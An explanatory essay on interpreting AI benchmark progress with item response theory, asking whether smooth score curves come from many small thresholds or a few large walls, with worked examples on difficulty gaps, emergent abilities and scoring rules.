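# Whether smooth AI progress consists of many small thresholds or a few large walls

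## Two explanations of a smooth curve, and how tests measure difficulty

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called *items*, on which researchers score AI models. The headline score is usually the percentage of items a model gets right, and it often rises fairly smoothly from one model to the next. This smooth curve could come from models getting past many small obstacles one at a time, or from models getting past a few large obstacles that aren't visible in the average. Item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models from educational testing, can reveal detail that the average hides because it starts from data on which AI model solved which items.

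The Remote Labor Index is a recent example of a rising curve. It consists of 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. Human evaluators compare each AI system's work with what a paid professional delivered, and the score is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index* put the best system at 2.5% when the benchmark came out in October 2025. By mid-2026, three successive Anthropic models had reached 4.17% (Opus 4.6), 8.3% (Opus 4.8) and 16.1% (Fable 5), according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. These scores correspond to 6, 10, 20, about 39 and 99 of the 240 projects, so each score is very roughly double the one before.

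Two hypothetical explanations fit the step from 20 projects to 39. The 19 extra projects may have been varied, each slightly harder than what Opus 4.8 could manage, and Fable 5 may have been slightly better at everything. Or most of them may have been 3D design jobs that had all failed for one reason, such as earlier systems being unable to look at a rendered scene and notice that it was wrong, and Fable 5 no longer had that problem. The score is 16.1% in either case.

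Each small obstacle in the mixed-bag story is a *threshold*, the narrow range of ability in which a model goes from mostly failing to mostly solving one task. A *wall* is an obstacle that takes far more time, computing power or new ideas to cross than the steps on either side, and crossing it lets models solve many tasks at once. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar contrast between abrupt jumps on narrow sets of tasks ("crashing waves") and broad, continuous gains ("rising tides"), and treats the two as ends of a continuum. Thresholds and walls seem to be ends of a continuum too. But a crashing wave matches only the jump that would follow crossing a wall, not the extra time, computing power or new ideas needed to cross it.

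A wall is easy to confuse with a *gap*, a stretch of the difficulty scale with few or no test items, because either can keep a score flat for a while before it changes. But a gap is a property of the test rather than a real obstacle to AI progress.

Benchmarks commonly have gaps, or ranges of difficulty that contain no items. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, estimated the difficulty of every item in 25 popular benchmarks and rescaled each benchmark to run from 0 to 1. Eight had a gap at least a tenth of the scale long. In the 2024 edition of AIME, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, the largest gap was 0.179. Gaps are expected in a test that small, but HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems, had one of 0.165. Sun and colleagues also prove that if a model improves only within a band of difficulty no wider than the largest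 gap, in the worst case no number of repeated runs will reveal the improvement.

They then tried to fill the gaps by having a language model rewrite existing problems until the new versions landed near the middle of a gap. On AIME 2024, adding three problems cut the combined length of the three largest gaps by about 36%, and the new problems came within 0.005 of the intended difficulty on average. Problems of intermediate difficulty could be written, but the competition hadn't included any, which is good evidence that these particular gaps were accidents of question writing. Finding a wall requires dates or costs as well as difficulties, because models might cross an empty stretch in a month, or get stuck one after another at the same place in a stretch full of problems.

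The distinction matters most for dangerous capabilities, which developers want to detect early. Suppose a developer tests whether its model can break into a company's network unaided, and the model fails. If a long series of thresholds leads up to that capability, models should manage easier versions of the attack first, and the developer can track their progress. If there is a wall in the way, models may have solved all the easier versions already, the full attack may stay out of reach for an unknown time, and then several dangerous tasks may become possible at about the same moment. The developer would need a different plan in each case, including a different estimate of how much warning it will get. Researchers have also begun to use IRT on safety tests. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) fits it to answers from up to 192 models on eight safety benchmarks.

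### Why an average cannot settle it

Suppose a new model scores 50% on a 100-item test where the old one scored 40%. The chance of success may have risen from 0.4 to 0.5 on every item, or it may have risen from 0 to 1 on ten items and stayed the same on the other ninety. Many mixtures of the two would also give 50%. The score is the average of the chances on all 100 items, so we can't work out the chance on each item from the score alone.

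*CurveShift* (Meng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a uniform rise in ability and an extra gain concentrated on hard tasks both raise the average score, so the average cannot show which of them happened, or whether both did.

The remedy is to look at results for single items. Every benchmark run produces them, but *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) complains that evaluators mostly throw them away after computing the average. The paper's archive, OpenEval, has more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 items, but for many benchmarks only averages are public. This is why *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts many benchmarks on one scale of capability, treats a model's average over the roughly 16,000 questions of MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, as a single data point. Using averages lets it cover a wide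 range of tasks but loses the information that would distinguish thresholds from walls.

### Item response theory

IRT starts from a table with a row for each model and a column for each item. Here is a made-up one, where 1 means solved:

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Model B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Model C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
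| Model D | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Items 1 and 5 don't help compare these models, since all of them solved item 1 and none solved item 5. Analysts usually drop such columns before they start, which is a problem if you care about an item that no model can do yet. Items 3 and 4 separate the two weaker models from the two stronger ones. Item 2 is odd because B solved it and C, which did better overall, did not.

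The analyst now looks for numbers that make this pattern of ones and zeros as likely as possible. Each model gets an *ability*. Each item gets a *difficulty*, which is the ability at which a model has an even chance of solving it. Because of that definition, abilities and difficulties are on the same scale. The simplest version is the one-parameter or Rasch model:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

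P is the chance that the model solves the item, and it depends only on the margin between ability and difficulty. If the margin is zero, the formula gives 1 / (1 + 1), or one half. As the margin grows, P climbs along an S-shaped curve, the logistic curve, towards 1. (The curve that turns margins into chances is called the link function. The logistic one is an assumption, and the units of the whole scale depend on it.)

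The Rasch model makes this curve equally steep for every item, and item 2 above suggests that items differ. The two-parameter model therefore gives each item a *discrimination* as well, which sets how steeply the chance of success rises with ability:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−discrimination × (ability − difficulty)))

If an easy item has difficulty −1 and a hard one has difficulty 2, a model of ability 1 has a margin of −1 on the hard item. Under the Rasch model, its chance of answering that item correctly is P = 1 / (1 + 2.718), or about 0.27. The table gives the chances for three abilities, and the last column gives them for the hard item with a discrimination of 3 instead of 1.

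| Ability | Easy item | Hard item | Hard item, discrimination 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 0.05 | below 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.95 |

With a discrimination of 3, a model goes from almost always failing the hard item to almost always solving it as its ability rises from 1 to 3. With a discrimination of 1, the same rise only takes it from sometimes solving the item to usually solving it. Discrimination determines how narrow an item's threshold is, because the distance on the ability scale between a 10% and a 90% chance of success is about 4.4 divided by the discrimination.

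In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) gave 24 models several sets of logic problems and fitted the two-parameter model to the results. One item, which they describe as especially good at separating models of similar strength, has a discrimination of about 2.45. By the rule above, its threshold is about 1.8 units wide on a scale where the standard deviation of the models' abilities is 1, so the chance of success rises fairly gradually with ability. This estimate is shaky because it rests on only 24 yes-or-no results, and Arkoudas and Batzoglou warn that discriminations are especially fragile in this situation.

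A model that knows nothing will still get about a quarter of four-option multiple-choice questions right by guessing. A third parameter accounts for this by raising the bottom of the curve to that level.

In practice, nobody knows the abilities or the difficulties beforehand. *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, 2018) describes the usual way to estimate them. Analysts start with a crude guess at the abilities, such as the number of items each model solved. They estimate the item parameters as if those abilities were correct, then re-estimate the abilities from the item parameters, and repeat both steps until the estimates stabilize. The formula uses only the margin between ability and difficulty, so adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty would change nothing. Analysts often fix the scale by setting the average ability to 0 and the standard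 deviation to 1.

The standard version of the method assumes that a single ability accounts for most of the differences between models. It also assumes independence, meaning that once you know a model's ability, knowing whether it solved one item doesn't help you predict whether it will solve another. Arkoudas and Batzoglou doubt both assumptions for one of their problem sets, where the items come in families and a model with the right trick for one problem tends to solve the others in its family. To get around this, they fitted separate statistical models to separate families. These families matter to the question of walls because a block of items that models tend to solve or fail together is roughly how a shared obstacle would appear in the table.

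The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published his model in 1960. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) traces the two-parameter version to Frederic Lord (1952), who worked on American standardised tests, and Birnbaum (1968). *Complexity distribution of agent policies* (2013) was an early proposal to describe AI agents with item response curves, and by 2015 and 2016 researchers were fitting IRT to the results of machine-learning classifiers and language-processing systems.

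### Models and items on one line

Since abilities and difficulties share a scale, models and items can be plotted along a single line in a chart called a Wright map. The map below condenses one by Arkoudas and Batzoglou for a task in which models write proofs in a very bare system of formal logic. The item counts are approximate and leave out problems that no model solved.

| Place on the line | Models | Items |
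|---|---|---|
| Above 2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro (3.27) | 67 |
| 1 to 2 | GPT-5.2 (1.58) | 44 |
| 0 to 1 | Ten models, including Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 | 19 |
| −1 to 0 | Nine models, including o4-mini, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4o | 13 |
| Below −1 | GPT-4.1, Mistral Magistral, Grok 3 | 2 |

A model has about an even chance of answering an item correctly when the item's difficulty matches its ability, a better chance on easier items and a worse chance on harder ones. Most of the items here lie above 1, where there are only two models, so the test separates the strongest models well but is nearly useless for ranking the weakest.

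In the full map, about thirty items cluster near 1.4 and more than sixty near 2.1, with only a handful in between. This gap may come from which models were tested, rather than from missing problems or the start of a wall. The fit uses only which models solved each item, so any two items with the same pattern of successes get the same difficulty. The cluster near 2.1 probably consists of problems that Gemini 3.1 Pro solved and no other model did. The data can place those problems somewhere around the 1.7-unit range between GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but can hardly rank them any further. Testing a few models of intermediate ability might well spread the cluster out and fill the gap without any new problems.

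## How separate thresholds add up to a smooth score

A benchmark score is an average over items, so its curve is an average of item curves. If a test has n items and P1 to Pn are a model's chances of solving them, the expected score is

Score = (P1 + P2 + … + Pn) / n

The probability that a model answers a given item correctly follows an S-shaped curve as the model's ability rises. Test statisticians call the average of these curves the test characteristic curve. Its shape depends mostly on where the items lie on the difficulty scale, and much less on how abruptly models master any one item.

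The slopes show why. The slope of an average is the average of the slopes, and under the two-parameter model the slope of a single item's curve is

Slope = discrimination × P × (1 − P)

This is largest when P is one half, which happens when the model's ability equals the item's difficulty, and it shrinks towards zero on both sides. On a 100-item test where every discrimination is 1, an item whose difficulty matches the model's ability adds 0.25 percentage points to the score per unit of ability. An item two units harder or easier adds about 0.1 points, and one four units away adds less than 0.02. So the score climbs faster when more items have difficulties close to the model's ability.

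Ignoring guessing, every item's curve rises from 0 to 1, whatever its discrimination. If the items are very steep, every P is close to 0 or 1, and the score is effectively the number of items whose difficulty the model has passed. The score then rises in steps, but with 100 items at 100 different difficulties, each step is only one point high, too small to notice on a chart.

### Two tests with a hundred thresholds each

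Suppose two tests each have 100 very steep items on a difficulty scale from 0 to 10. The first has ten items in every unit of the scale. The second has 50 items between 0 and 3, 50 between 7 and 10, and none in the middle. The table gives each test's score at three ability levels. The last two columns give the scores for the same tests with gradual items, whose discrimination is 1.

| Ability | Even test, steep items | Split test, steep items | Even test, gradual items | Split test, gradual items |
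|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30% | 50% | 30% | 40% |
| 5 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 7 | 70% | 50% | 70% | 60% |

If ability rises by one unit a year, the even test with steep items gains ten points every year for a decade. The split test gains about 17 points a year for three years, then nothing for four years, then about 17 points a year again. The plateau comes entirely from the gap in the test, but someone who saw only the split test's chart might conclude that AI progress had stalled and then restarted.

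The score on the even test is almost the same whether success on each task rises steeply or gradually. So a smooth score is no evidence that models learn single tasks gradually. The chart would still be a straight line even if each of the hundred tasks went abruptly from impossible to easy.

Steepness does matter on the split test. With gradual items, the four-year standstill becomes a slowdown in which the score still gains about 21 points, because models keep getting more reliable on the items below the gap and have started to solve a few above it. A gap therefore shows up clearly only if the items on either side are steep or the gap is wide compared with their thresholds.

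### Averaging over several benchmarks

Combining benchmarks smooths the curve further. Imagine four benchmarks on the same scale from 0 to 10, each with one gap two units long: 1 to 3, 3 to 5, 5 to 7 and 7 to 9. (The largest gap in AIME 2024 was nearly as long relative to the scale.) Each benchmark spreads its items evenly over the other eight units, so outside its gap its score rises by 12.5 points per unit of ability, again assuming steep items.

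A model moving from 1 to 3 gains nothing on the first benchmark and 12.5 points per unit on each of the other three, so the average gains 37.5 / 4, or about 9.4 points per unit. The same is true in the other three gaps, so the average's slope is 12.5 points per unit at the two ends of the scale and about 9.4 everywhere in between. At one unit a year, the average keeps rising even though each benchmark plateaus for two years.

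The average rises smoothly only because the four benchmarks have their gaps in different places. If all four gaps were between 3 and 5, the average would go flat there too.

The same arithmetic can hide real obstacles. Suppose the horizontal axis shows years instead of ability, and the four benchmarks measure separate skills, such as mathematics, programming, reading images and planning. If each skill hits a wall that lasts two years, at a different time from the others, the average still rises by at least 9.4 points a year. A few large walls can therefore produce a smooth curve even if every benchmark has items at every difficulty.

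### From ability to the calendar

Charts of AI progress usually have dates on the horizontal axis, which adds a second source of bends. The yearly gain is a product:

Points per year = points per unit of ability × units of ability per year

The first factor describes the test, and the second describes how fast models improve. A plateau can come from either one being close to zero, and a chart of scores over time can't show which.

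The two factors can also cancel out. Suppose a new training method raises models from ability 3 to ability 7 in one month. The score on the split test is about 50% both before and after the breakthrough. If ability otherwise grows by one unit a year, the score rises by 17 points a year for three years, stays flat for a month, then rises by 17 points a year for another three. Developers don't release models often enough for anyone to notice a one-month pause, so the chart looks like a straight line. On the even test, the same breakthrough would raise the score from 30% to 70% in that month.

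A slow stretch can disappear as well. If models take four years instead of one to get from 4 to 5, but the test has four times as many items per unit there as elsewhere, the score keeps rising at its usual rate. This could happen naturally, since test writers have good reason to add items at the level where current models are struggling. So a steady score doesn't rule out a wall that took models years to get past, or a breakthrough that moved them far ahead in weeks.

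### Items on which larger models do worse

All the item curves so far go up, as they do in standard IRT models with positive discriminations. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, found groups of questions whose curves don't. They ran 56 language models on the 14,042 questions of MMLU, sorted the questions into ten groups by difficulty, and plotted each group's results against the models' training compute. They scored models by the probability each assigned to the right answer, so that small improvements would count.

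On hard questions, results first got worse with more computing power and then improved. On easy questions, they improved, got worse, and then improved again. In the smaller models these trends roughly cancelled out, so the overall score hardly changed. It began rising sharply at about the point where results on the easy questions started to improve for the second time.

One of the hard questions asks which way heat *doesn't* flow according to the second law of thermodynamics. The right answer is "cold to hot without external energy", and small models gave it an average probability of 0.18, below the 0.25 expected from guessing among four options. They gave 0.29 to "hot to cold without external energy", which would be right without the "doesn't". A model that has learned some physics but overlooks the negation therefore does worse than random guessing.

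Some of the pattern may come from the sorting, because Wu and Lo ranked the questions by how the smaller models did on them and then plotted those same models. Still, the case shows that performance on groups of questions can change a lot while the average stays flat. To forecast the later rise, Wu and Lo fitted separate curves to easy and hard questions, using only models below the take-off point. Their forecast was better than that of a single S-shaped curve fitted to the overall score. This is encouraging but not a clean test, since they chose the shapes of the curves after seeing the pattern.

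### When the scoring rule creates the jump

Averaging can make sharp changes look smooth, but a scoring rule can do the reverse and make gradual improvement look like a jump. Researchers worked out this scoring effect in a dispute about "emergent abilities", which began in 2022 with models that are now out of date.

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted it. Its charts show eight examples from five families of models. In one, GPT-3 models score close to zero on short arithmetic problems over several orders of magnitude of training computation, until a model with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) does clearly better.

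Another example is Word in Context, which tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance when given a single worked example, and its developers suggested that its architecture might be the reason. PaLM, a later Google model with a broadly similar architecture and about eight times the training computation, beat chance. More computing power was enough to overcome an obstacle that had seemed to require a new idea.

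Some of these jumps are largely due to wide gaps in size between the models tested. On MMLU, the Gopher model with 7 billion parameters scored at about chance, and the next largest, with 280 billion, scored far above it. According to figures from Wei and colleagues, the larger model used about 43 times as much training computation, while earlier steps in the family were three- to fivefold increases. The improvement may have been quite gradual, but there was no model in between to show it.

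Wei and colleagues sorted the 210 tasks of BIG-bench, a large collection of tests for language models, by eye. BIG-bench's creators had proposed two formulas for the same purpose, which Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, set out. Both formulas start with the difference between the best and the worst score in a family of models, and give it a minus sign if the worst score belongs to the larger model. They then divide by a typical step between neighbouring models:

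- Linearity = range / square root of the *mean* squared step
- Breakthroughness = range / square root of the *median* squared step

If five models score 0, 20, 40, 60 and 80, every step is 20, and linearity and breakthroughness both equal 4. If they score 0, 1, 2, 3 and 80, the steps are 1, 1, 1 and 77. The median step is 1, so breakthroughness is 80 / 1, or 80. The large step raises the mean used for linearity, which falls to about 2.1. The measures distinguish steady progress from a sudden jump, but they use model sizes only to put the models in order, so a family with one large gap in its range of sizes, like Gopher, can get a high breakthroughness from a steady trend.

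In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of the jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. Suppose a model must write a number with several digits and gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others. Exact-match scoring gives credit only if the whole number is right. For a number with L digits, the chance of that is p multiplied by itself L times:

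Exact-match accuracy = p^L

| Chance per digit | Exact match, 5 digits | Exact match, 20 digits | Average wrong digits out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% | below 0.001% | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 17% | 0.08% | 1.5 |
| 0.8 | 33% | 1.2% | 1.0 |
| 0.9 | 59% | 12% | 0.5 |
| 0.95 | 77% | 36% | 0.25 |
| 0.99 | 95% | 82% | 0.05 |

As the chance of getting each digit right rises from 0.5 to 0.8, accuracy on 20-digit answers stays near zero. It then rises from 12% at 0.9 to 82% at 0.99. Throughout, the average number of wrong digits falls in proportion to the error rate per digit. In IRT terms, longer answers are harder items. A model has an even chance of getting a five-digit answer right when its accuracy per digit is about 87%, but it needs about 97% for a 20-digit answer.

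Small tests exaggerate the effect. A model with a true accuracy of 0.08% will almost always score zero on 100 questions, so it looks incapable even though it is improving. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that errors in real models aren't independent, but their results still came close to the formula.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on four GPT-3 models, which multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit ones. Under exact match, scores on the longer answers jumped as the models got larger. When they rescored the same outputs by how many symbols had to be inserted, deleted or replaced to correct them, the scores improved steadily instead. When they kept exact match but added many more test questions, even the smallest model did better than chance.

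They also examined the emergent abilities that others had reported on BIG-bench. More than 92% appeared under two scoring rules, exact match and a multiple-choice grade that gives 1 if the right option gets the highest probability and 0 otherwise. It would help to know how many BIG-bench tasks use those two rules, since popular rules will account for many of the jumps in any case. For LaMDA, a Google model family whose outputs were public, they replaced the multiple-choice grade with the Brier score, which measures how far the probability of the right answer is from 1, and the jumps disappeared. They also created jumps deliberately, using image classifiers that improved smoothly on single pictures but seemed to gain a sudden ability when the rule required several correct answers in a row.

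Wei and colleagues had earlier noted that exact match could disguise small improvements. They checked six BIG-bench tasks on which small LaMDA models scored close to chance, and found that the probability those models gave to the right answers was already improving. But they thought this explained only part of what they saw, because jumps also appeared on multiple-choice tasks, which don't require long answers, and under scoring rules that give partial credit.

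Neither point is decisive. Multiple-choice grading has its own cut-off, since a model gets no credit for raising the probability of the right option from 5% to 24% if another option is at 30%. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) gives the simplest case, in which a hidden score rises steadily with the logarithm of model size, but the test reports only whether that score has passed a fixed mark, so the reported result jumps from 0 to 1. Simulations by Schaeffer and colleagues show that BLEU and one version of ROUGE, two common partial-credit rules, also change sharply when the error rate changes a little.

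### Jumps that remain under smoother scoring

Schaeffer and colleagues left open the possibility of real jumps, and later work has found some that remain under a smoother score. When Wu and Lo scored models by the probability of the right answer, the jump on a BIG-bench test of questions in Persian became a smooth rise, as the metric explanation predicts. Scores on MMLU and the BIG-bench arithmetic test still rose sharply.

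Zhao, Qin and colleagues studied how chance in training can cause jumps, a possibility both sides had mostly ignored. They trained small models of several sizes to add numbers of up to 35 digits, with 200 copies at each size. Copies of the same size differed only in their random seed, which sets a model's starting values and the order of its training data. When tested on 40-digit numbers, the copies at many sizes fell into two groups, one that could do the longer sums and one that mostly could not.

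As the models got larger, the share of successful copies and their average accuracy mostly rose gradually, while the most common result jumped from failure to success. Developers normally train one model per size, so they could easily see a sudden jump, or could see a steady rise with different seeds. The average over runs hides the jumps in single runs, just as a benchmark average hides the thresholds of single items.

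The two groups were still there when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact match with a continuous measure of error, so the scoring rule had not created them. There was also a real threshold in size. No copy succeeded at the smallest sizes, and successful ones appeared abruptly once the models had three layers, well before success became the usual outcome. These were tiny models on an artificial task, and the same may not hold for large ones. If it does, the size at which a skill first appears in a published model is partly a matter of chance, and a smaller model might have had the skill with a different seed. (Skills can also appear suddenly in the course of a single training run, which is a separate matter.)

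A jump under one scoring rule is weak evidence of a sudden change in the model, and Zhao recommends trying a continuous score, separate groups of easy and hard items, and different prompts before calling an ability emergent. But some jumps remain after such checks, and a smoother score isn't always better. If a program has to run or a bank transfer has to reach the right account, a nearly correct answer may be worthless, and exact match then measures what people care about. The same is true of long tasks that need many successes in a row.

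In a second experiment, Zhao and colleagues took a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, reset part of its final layers at random in 80 different ways, and trained each version further on news text mixed with MMLU questions. When MMLU questions made up 5% of the mix, most versions scored close to 0%, below the 25% expected from guessing, because they didn't produce valid multiple-choice answers. At a 10% share, the versions split into one group scoring near 0% and another scoring 25% or more. Above a 20% share, all 80 versions scored around 25% or better.

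Learning the answer format made thousands of questions answerable at about the same time, whatever their subject. A wall would produce the same block pattern in item-level results, but this obstacle was easy to overcome. A little more practice was enough, and a model three times the size overcame it with the 10% mix in every run.

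## What question-by-question results could reveal

Researchers can search a table of each model's results on each question for blocks like the one in the Qwen experiment, where thousands of questions became answerable together. A direct test would compare the real table with two kinds of simulated table, one in which question difficulties are densely spread and one in which they form a few separate clusters. No published study appears to have made that comparison, but researchers have carried out most of the steps separately, and their results show where the test could go wrong.

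### The test, step by step

The researcher first needs a large table of results for each task. Bulut (2026) built one in *Model or Scaffold?* from the public files of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues. It covers 166 runs from October 2023 to September 2026. Bulut dropped two other runs because their files were broken. One had a reported score of 69.6%, but its file marked every task as failed. Including it would have made a recent model look incapable of the easiest tasks.

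The researcher then fits an IRT model and plots the difficulties. Many small thresholds should give a continuous spread, and a few walls should give clusters with gaps between them. But a smooth spread also leaves some gaps by chance. If n items fall at random on a scale from 0 to 1, with one item at each end, the average length of the largest gap is

Expected largest gap = (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(n − 1)) / (n − 1)

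The table compares this figure with the gaps that Sun and colleagues found in four benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Items | Expected largest gap | Largest gap found |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 0.14 | 0.179 |
| HumanEval | 164 | 0.035 | 0.165 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 0.014 | 0.058 |
| ZebraLogic | 1,000 | 0.0075 | 0.027 |

The gap in AIME is only a little longer than chance would produce. The other three are about four or five times as long as chance would produce if difficulties were spread evenly, but that is a strict baseline. A bell-shaped spread has few items at either end, so it leaves longer gaps there even without walls. The dense version of the simulation should therefore follow the overall shape of the benchmark's difficulties and smooth out only the clusters.

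For the wall version, the researcher draws the same number of items from, say, four narrow clusters. Both versions use as many models as the real table, and each invented result is random, with the chance of success taken from the IRT formula. The researcher makes a thousand tables of each kind and fits them all with the same software. If the largest gap in the real table is typical of one kind and rare in the other, that is evidence for the explanation that makes it typical.

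Refitting the invented tables matters because estimation errors blur clusters. If the abilities are known and every discrimination is 1, the standard error of an item's difficulty is about

Standard error = 1 / √(number of models × average of P × (1 − P))

With 30 models and an average of 0.15, this is 0.47. Two equal clusters merge into a single hump unless they are about twice that far apart, or 0.94 units. The required distance is about 1.5 units with 12 models and about 0.4 with 166.

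Running each model repeatedly also helps estimate how difficult each item is. Sun and colleagues used 12 models for most of their benchmarks, but ran each one up to 32 times per item, and the difficulty estimates stayed stable when they left out one model at a time. Extra runs add little information about an item that is far too easy or far too hard for every model tested.

Bulut checked the fit on simulated leaderboards of 15 models combined with six scaffolds (the programs that give a model its tools and prompts). The estimated difficulties had a correlation of 0.96 with the true ones. Because the true difficulties had a standard deviation of 1.5, that correlation still leaves typical errors of a little over 0.4, large enough that clusters less than about 0.9 units apart would merge. A fit can therefore rank tasks very well and still be too imprecise to distinguish between the two explanations.

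### Signs of a wall

If there is a wall, successive models should cluster just below it. A chart of abilities would show models from different companies and dates at nearly the same level, then a gap, then the models that got past the wall.

A gap in the difficulty of the test items can also make models bunch together. On the split test described earlier, with steep items, models with true abilities of 4, 5 and 6 all solve the same 50 items, so the fit gives them the same estimated ability. To find out whether the models are really stuck, the researcher needs a second test with items inside the gap. Models held up by a wall would bunch on that test as well.

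Another sign of a wall is a group of items that go from failed to solved in the same generation of models. Hu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Benchmarks Reliable?*, have a way to measure this. They ordered six Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, by their performance on each benchmark, and collected 20 answers from each model to each item. For each item, they located the midpoint of the rise in accuracy and measured how much of the ordering the middle half of the rise covered.

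Many narrow rises with the same midpoint would suggest a wall. Rises were widest on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and much narrower on PopQA and TriviaQA, which test factual knowledge. But six models have only five intervals between them, so hundreds of questions must fall in the same interval whatever their difficulties.

Even with more models, the Wright map remains ambiguous. When one model fails a group of items and the next answers them correctly, the items may have nearly the same difficulty, or they may span a wide range of difficulty and the second model may be much more capable. Meng and colleagues get an independent measure of difficulty from labels that people assigned without looking at the models' results.

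The computation needed to solve an item is another independent check. On *GIM* (2026), a benchmark of 820 items, the number of tokens (pieces of text) that models processed per item rose roughly exponentially with estimated difficulty. A sudden jump in such a curve would be worth investigating, but it wouldn't prove there is a wall, because the computation needed to answer a question is different from the resources needed to build a model that can answer it.

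### How irregular the waits should be

Walls should also make the waits between gains irregular. Suppose models have to get past n equal obstacles one after another, and the time each takes is random, with an exponential distribution and mean m. The chance of getting past an obstacle next month is then the same however long people have been trying, and the standard deviation of each wait is also m.

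The total time has a mean of n × m. If the waits are independent, their variances (squared standard deviations) also add up, to n × m², so the standard deviation of the total is √n × m. As a share of the mean, the spread is

Relative spread = (√n × m) / (n × m) = 1 / √n

The table applies this to a stretch of progress that takes ten years on average.

| Obstacles | Average wait for each | Total time | Relative spread | Chance of crossing none in a given year |
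|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 years | 10 ± 1 years | 10% | below 0.01% |
| 25 | 0.4 years | 10 ± 2 years | 20% | 8% |
| 4 | 2.5 years | 10 ± 5 years | 50% | 67% |

One wall can make the total time uncertain even when every other obstacle is small. If one wall takes five years on average and 99 small thresholds together take another five, the standard deviation of the total time is about five years, roughly the same as for four equal walls that together average ten years.

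Release schedules complicate the calculation, because outsiders learn of a crossing only when a developer releases a model. If models come out every six months, the hundred-obstacle case gives about five crossings per release, plus or minus two. Uneven releases can make steady progress look irregular. At the same underlying rate, waits of three and nine months give expected gains of 2.5 and 7.5 crossings. Dividing each gain by the time since the last release corrects for this, but it doesn't show when each crossing happened.

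The assumption that obstacles fall independently fails when one technique overcomes several of them. If every new technique gets models past ten thresholds at once, a hundred thresholds behave like ten obstacles, and the relative spread rises from 10% to 32%. The arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, may be an example. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures. A separate trend for reasoning models, with a one-off jump and a rise two to three times as fast, best described those three. But within the same few months, developers also increased computing power at answer time and used more reinforcement learning (training by reward), so it isn't clear how many obstacles fell or which change was responsible.

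Regular waits don't rule out walls either. Suppose getting past each wall takes 16 times as much training computation as the last, and developers quadruple that computation every year. Each wall then takes exactly two years. The exponential calculation is better suited to obstacles that need a new idea than to those that need a known amount of computing power.

### Where a benchmark measures precisely

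All of these signs depend on measuring abilities accurately around the suspected wall. The *test information* is a measure of how precisely a test can do this at a given ability:

Information = sum over all items of discrimination² × P × (1 − P)

Standard error of ability = 1 / √information

Information, like the slope of a test's score, is highest where the test has many items, especially steep ones. The table gives the standard error at ability 5 for the two 100-item tests used earlier. The split test has no items with difficulties between 3 and 7.

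| | Even test | Split test |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination 1 | 0.32 | 0.52 |
| Discrimination 3 | 0.18 | 2.0 |

Steeper items make the even test more precise and the split test much less precise, because a model in the middle of the gap will almost certainly solve every item below the gap and fail every item above it. An error of 2 is half the width of the gap.

Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, also measures the strongest models less precisely. In *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset*, Sharma, Nadela and Matteson (2026) fitted the two-parameter model to 29 AI models' answers to 428 of its questions. The information these questions gave about a model's ability peaked at an ability of −0.35 and dropped sharply above 0, where the strongest models were.

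The estimated item difficulties ranged from −2.06 to 5.67, but the middle 80% of the models had abilities between −1.14 and −0.26. Researchers need models with abilities near an item's difficulty to estimate that difficulty well. The estimates for the hardest items are therefore close to guesswork, and a gap among them would mean very little.

Older benchmarks often lack items that are hard enough for the best models. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Benchmarks?*, fitted an IRT model to 41,871 items from 11 benchmarks and found few items with difficulties above 1, while the best of their 12 models had abilities well above 3. A model could get past several obstacles between those levels and its score would hardly change.

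### What else could look like a wall

Near-duplicate questions can make a small threshold look like a large wall. Models will start solving twenty rewordings of one problem at about the same time, and it will look as if one obstacle had blocked twenty different tasks. Researchers find such groups by checking whether results on different questions remain correlated after accounting for each model's overall ability.

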